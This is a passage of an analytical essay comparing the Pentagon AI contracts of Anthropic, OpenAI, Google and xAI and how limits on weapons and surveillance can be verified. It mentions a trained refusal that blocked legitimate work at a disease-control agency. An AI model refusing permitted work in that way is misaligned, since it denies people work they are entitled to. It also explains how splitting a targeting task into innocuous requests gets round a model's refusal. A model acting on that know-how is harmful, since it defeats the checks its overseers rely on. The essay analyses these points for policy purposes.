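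The appeal to law also has a weakness, because the Pentagon writes the main American policy on autonomous weapons, so "all lawful uses" lets it set many of its own limits. Congress had not passed the Senate committee's proposed rules on autonomous weapons when Anthropic refused, and still had not by October. A company's refusal would be hard to defend if it overruled a decision by Congress.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

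OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post and published excerpts the next day. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", but not to independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". On March 2, after criticism, OpenAI announced an added term barring the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans.

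Both clauses are narrower than they first appear. The weapons clause may prohibit very little, because Directive 3000.09 doesn't generally require human control. The other clause covers only what is done "intentionally". Anthropic had warned that Claude might collect "more information about U.S. persons than the user intended", and an agency that did this by accident would arguably not breach OpenAI's clause.

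OpenAI said its other protections included running its models only in the cloud, keeping control of its safety software and involving employees with security clearances. In an internal message that leaked in March, Amodei called the safety layer in this deal "safety theater". He runs a competitor that had just lost the business, so his opinion needs independent support. The full contract isn't public.

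Google reached an agreement on classified work in April 2026. According to The Information, a technology news site, the agreement allows "any lawful government purpose" but says the AI "is not intended for, and should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Lawyers usually read "should not" as weaker than "shall not". The contract reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions and requires it to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Google had left Project Maven in 2018 and then promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped that pledge in February 2025.

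Elon Musk's company xAI agreed in February 2026 to let the Pentagon use its model Grok on classified systems for any lawful purpose, according to press reports. xAI doesn't appear to have published the terms.

| Supplier | Autonomous weapons | Domestic surveillance | How the terms are known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (terms the Pentagon rejected) | Lethal autonomous warfare prohibited | Mass surveillance of Americans prohibited | Court record |
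| OpenAI | Prohibited where law or policy requires human control | Prohibited if intentional | Excerpts that OpenAI published |
| Google | "Should not" without appropriate human oversight | "Should not" without appropriate human oversight | Press report on an unpublished contract |
| xAI | No known limit beyond the law | No known limit beyond the law | Press reports |

The table only compares wording. OpenAI's cloud-only rule might restrict weapons more in practice than its weapons clause, since a drone that loses its data link can't reach a model in the cloud. But a server could still use the model to direct drones that stay connected.

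### When the policy behind a clause changes

Clauses that refer to existing policy became more important in June, when Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09. If the new version let a local commander approve the railway drone without realistic testing or review by senior officials, the wording of a supplier's contract would determine what it could still object to.

If the contract requires the Pentagon to follow "Department policy" without specifying the date of that policy, the new policy replaces the old one and the commander may launch, which means the Pentagon has loosened the supplier's limit without asking the supplier.

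If the contract cites the version of January 25, 2023, that version's requirements remain in force as contract terms. The Pentagon would still be obligated to the supplier to conduct realistic testing, even after dropping that requirement from its own policy. But the old exceptions would also remain, including the waiver for urgent military need.

A ban that doesn't mention policy, like Anthropic's, would be unaffected by the rewrite. Claude couldn't choose the drone's targets under either version.

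OpenAI has said that its contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes wouldn't loosen its limits. The published text only partly supports this. It cites the directive by its 2023 date when it describes testing, but the phrase about what "Department policy requires" has no date. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that this phrase means the policy in force when the AI is used. The unpublished parts of the contract may settle the question.

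Even a strict limit on how the military uses a model lasts only as long as the contract. Anthropic's agreement would have expired in July 2027, and the government can normally end a contract early for its own convenience. A supplier that won't accept new terms can refuse the next contract, but by then the Pentagon may have a replacement.

### Bans, safeguards and evidence

A supplier can offer a ban on a use, a technical safeguard, and evidence of the model's reliability. The dispute was mostly about bans, which are the hardest of the three for the supplier to verify on a classified network.

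| What the supplier offers | Example | What it can verify on a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on a use | Claude may not choose whom a weapon attacks | Almost nothing, unless the customer reports its uses |
| Technical safeguard | The model has learned to refuse such requests | That the safeguard worked in tests before delivery |
| Evidence about reliability | Error rates on realistic target files | Its own test results, but not accuracy on secret data |

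Anthropic's ban was purely contractual, with no technical means of enforcement. The company couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts or directly observe how the Pentagon used Claude. A monitor in Claude Gov gives prompts a risk score, but it can't stop anything, and Anthropic can't read the scores. If an officer had used Claude to run an autonomous attack, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from news reports.

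An inspector with the right clearances could check on the supplier's behalf, examining a random sample of uses and telling the company only whether any of them breached the contract. If 1% of uses were breaches, an inspector who examined 300 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The Pentagon's inspector general could do this without involving the company in any operation.

A trained refusal is part of the model the customer receives, so it doesn't depend on the supplier's access. But it can respond only to what is in the request. Claude may refuse to choose a target for a drone, but if a program sends it two lists of numbers to find which has the higher score, nothing in the request shows that a drone will attack the higher-scoring target. A refusal can also block legitimate work, as it did at the disease-control agency. After the September ruling, a supplier that adds refusals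 without the Pentagon's agreement also gives the Pentagon grounds for a designation.

A supplier can more easily control where its model runs. If it has never handed over a copy small enough to run on a drone, it can be fairly sure that no drone carries one, unless somebody stole it. OpenAI's cloud-only rule is a limit of this kind. OpenAI's cleared employees might also see more than Anthropic could, but OpenAI hasn't published what they can see on a classified system.

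Evidence about reliability requires the least trust between the two sides, because the supplier can produce much of it before the Pentagon receives the model. Suppose Anthropic invents 2,000 target files, asks Claude to summarize them, and finds that 10 summaries leave out the date of the last observation. The error rate is about 0.5%, with a plausible range of roughly 0.2 to 0.9%. At the Iran war's average pace of 340 targets a day, one or two summaries would lack the date each day. An officer who knew the error rate would have a reason to look for the date in the original file.

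The supplier can't know whether real files are harder than its invented ones. The Pentagon can find out with its own data, and it already tests each version of Claude with prompts that imitate real work. But it has no duty to give the results to the officers who rely on the model, or to report errors found in use to the supplier so that engineers can fix them. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by large Pentagon AI suppliers. Such a law would achieve little on classified networks unless the Pentagon also had to report errors to the supplier, which otherwise wouldn't hear about them.

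### Amodei's answer about Minab

In June 2026 Bloomberg asked Amodei about Claude's reported role in American targeting. He said Anthropic didn't know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike on the Minab school, and that such use wouldn't have violated the company's restrictions.

The first part of his answer is consistent with the court record, since Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon asks Claude. More than three months after the strike, the company had no way to find out whether Claude had been used on the school's file. Claude was part of Maven at the time of the strike, but no public evidence connects the model to this target.

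He was also right about the restrictions. Anthropic prohibited lethal autonomous warfare, but at Minab people built the target list, approved it and launched the missiles. The ban would not have applied even if the approving officer had spent only seven seconds on the file, or if Claude had copied an old label into a confident summary. OpenAI's weapons clause wouldn't have applied either, because a person approved the strike.

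A ban on autonomy therefore protects against machines attacking without approval, but a person could still approve a strike without checking the target. Most AI-assisted strikes so far seem to have involved a human decision, so the restriction at the center of the dispute would have affected few of them. It could matter much more if the Pentagon moves toward the AI-initiated actions described in its new targeting doctrine.

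A supplier could try to restrict the quality of review, for example with a contract that forbids using the model's output to support a strike on a fixed building unless a person has checked an image taken within the last 30 days. This rule might have prevented the Minab strike, if the imagery really was seven years old. But the Pentagon would object to it more strongly than to either of Anthropic's limits, because it would put a company's rule inside the targeting process. The supplier also couldn't verify compliance, and 30 days might be too strict for an airbase and too lax for a rented warehouse. It would be better for Congress or the Pentagon to write such a rule.

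The supplier can still design the product to make good review easier. Claude could begin every summary of a target with the date someone last observed the site, or a warning that the file has no date. It could also avoid the word "known" unless it can point to the original source. Neither feature blocks an operation or requires a phone call, so the Pentagon would have little reason to object. Palantir added a broadly similar check to Maven after the strike, although it had disclaimed responsibility for the underlying data.

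### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft was able to enforce a limit on a military customer because it ran the service itself. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's main electronic surveillance unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft's cloud. Their sources said the recordings had helped officers research targets for air strikes in Gaza. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

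Microsoft opened a review and, on September 25, told employees that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the investigators had relied on the company's business records and hadn't read the customer's data. The records supported parts of the reporting, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands. Anthropic had no comparable records because it couldn't see into the systems Claude ran on.

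Microsoft had nevertheless missed the problem in its first review. In May 2025, it said it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza, and it acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers. The company learned where to look only from journalists with sources inside the unit.

The case also gives the Pentagon an argument, because Microsoft cut off services to a military unit during a war, which is what Michael feared Anthropic would do. The situations differ, since Microsoft was enforcing its terms against a foreign government and Anthropic couldn't have switched anything off. But an American commander who depends on a supplier's cloud could reasonably want a contract that rules out a sudden cutoff, perhaps by requiring several months' notice.

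The withdrawal may have changed little for the people whose calls were recorded. The Guardian reported that the unit moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud.
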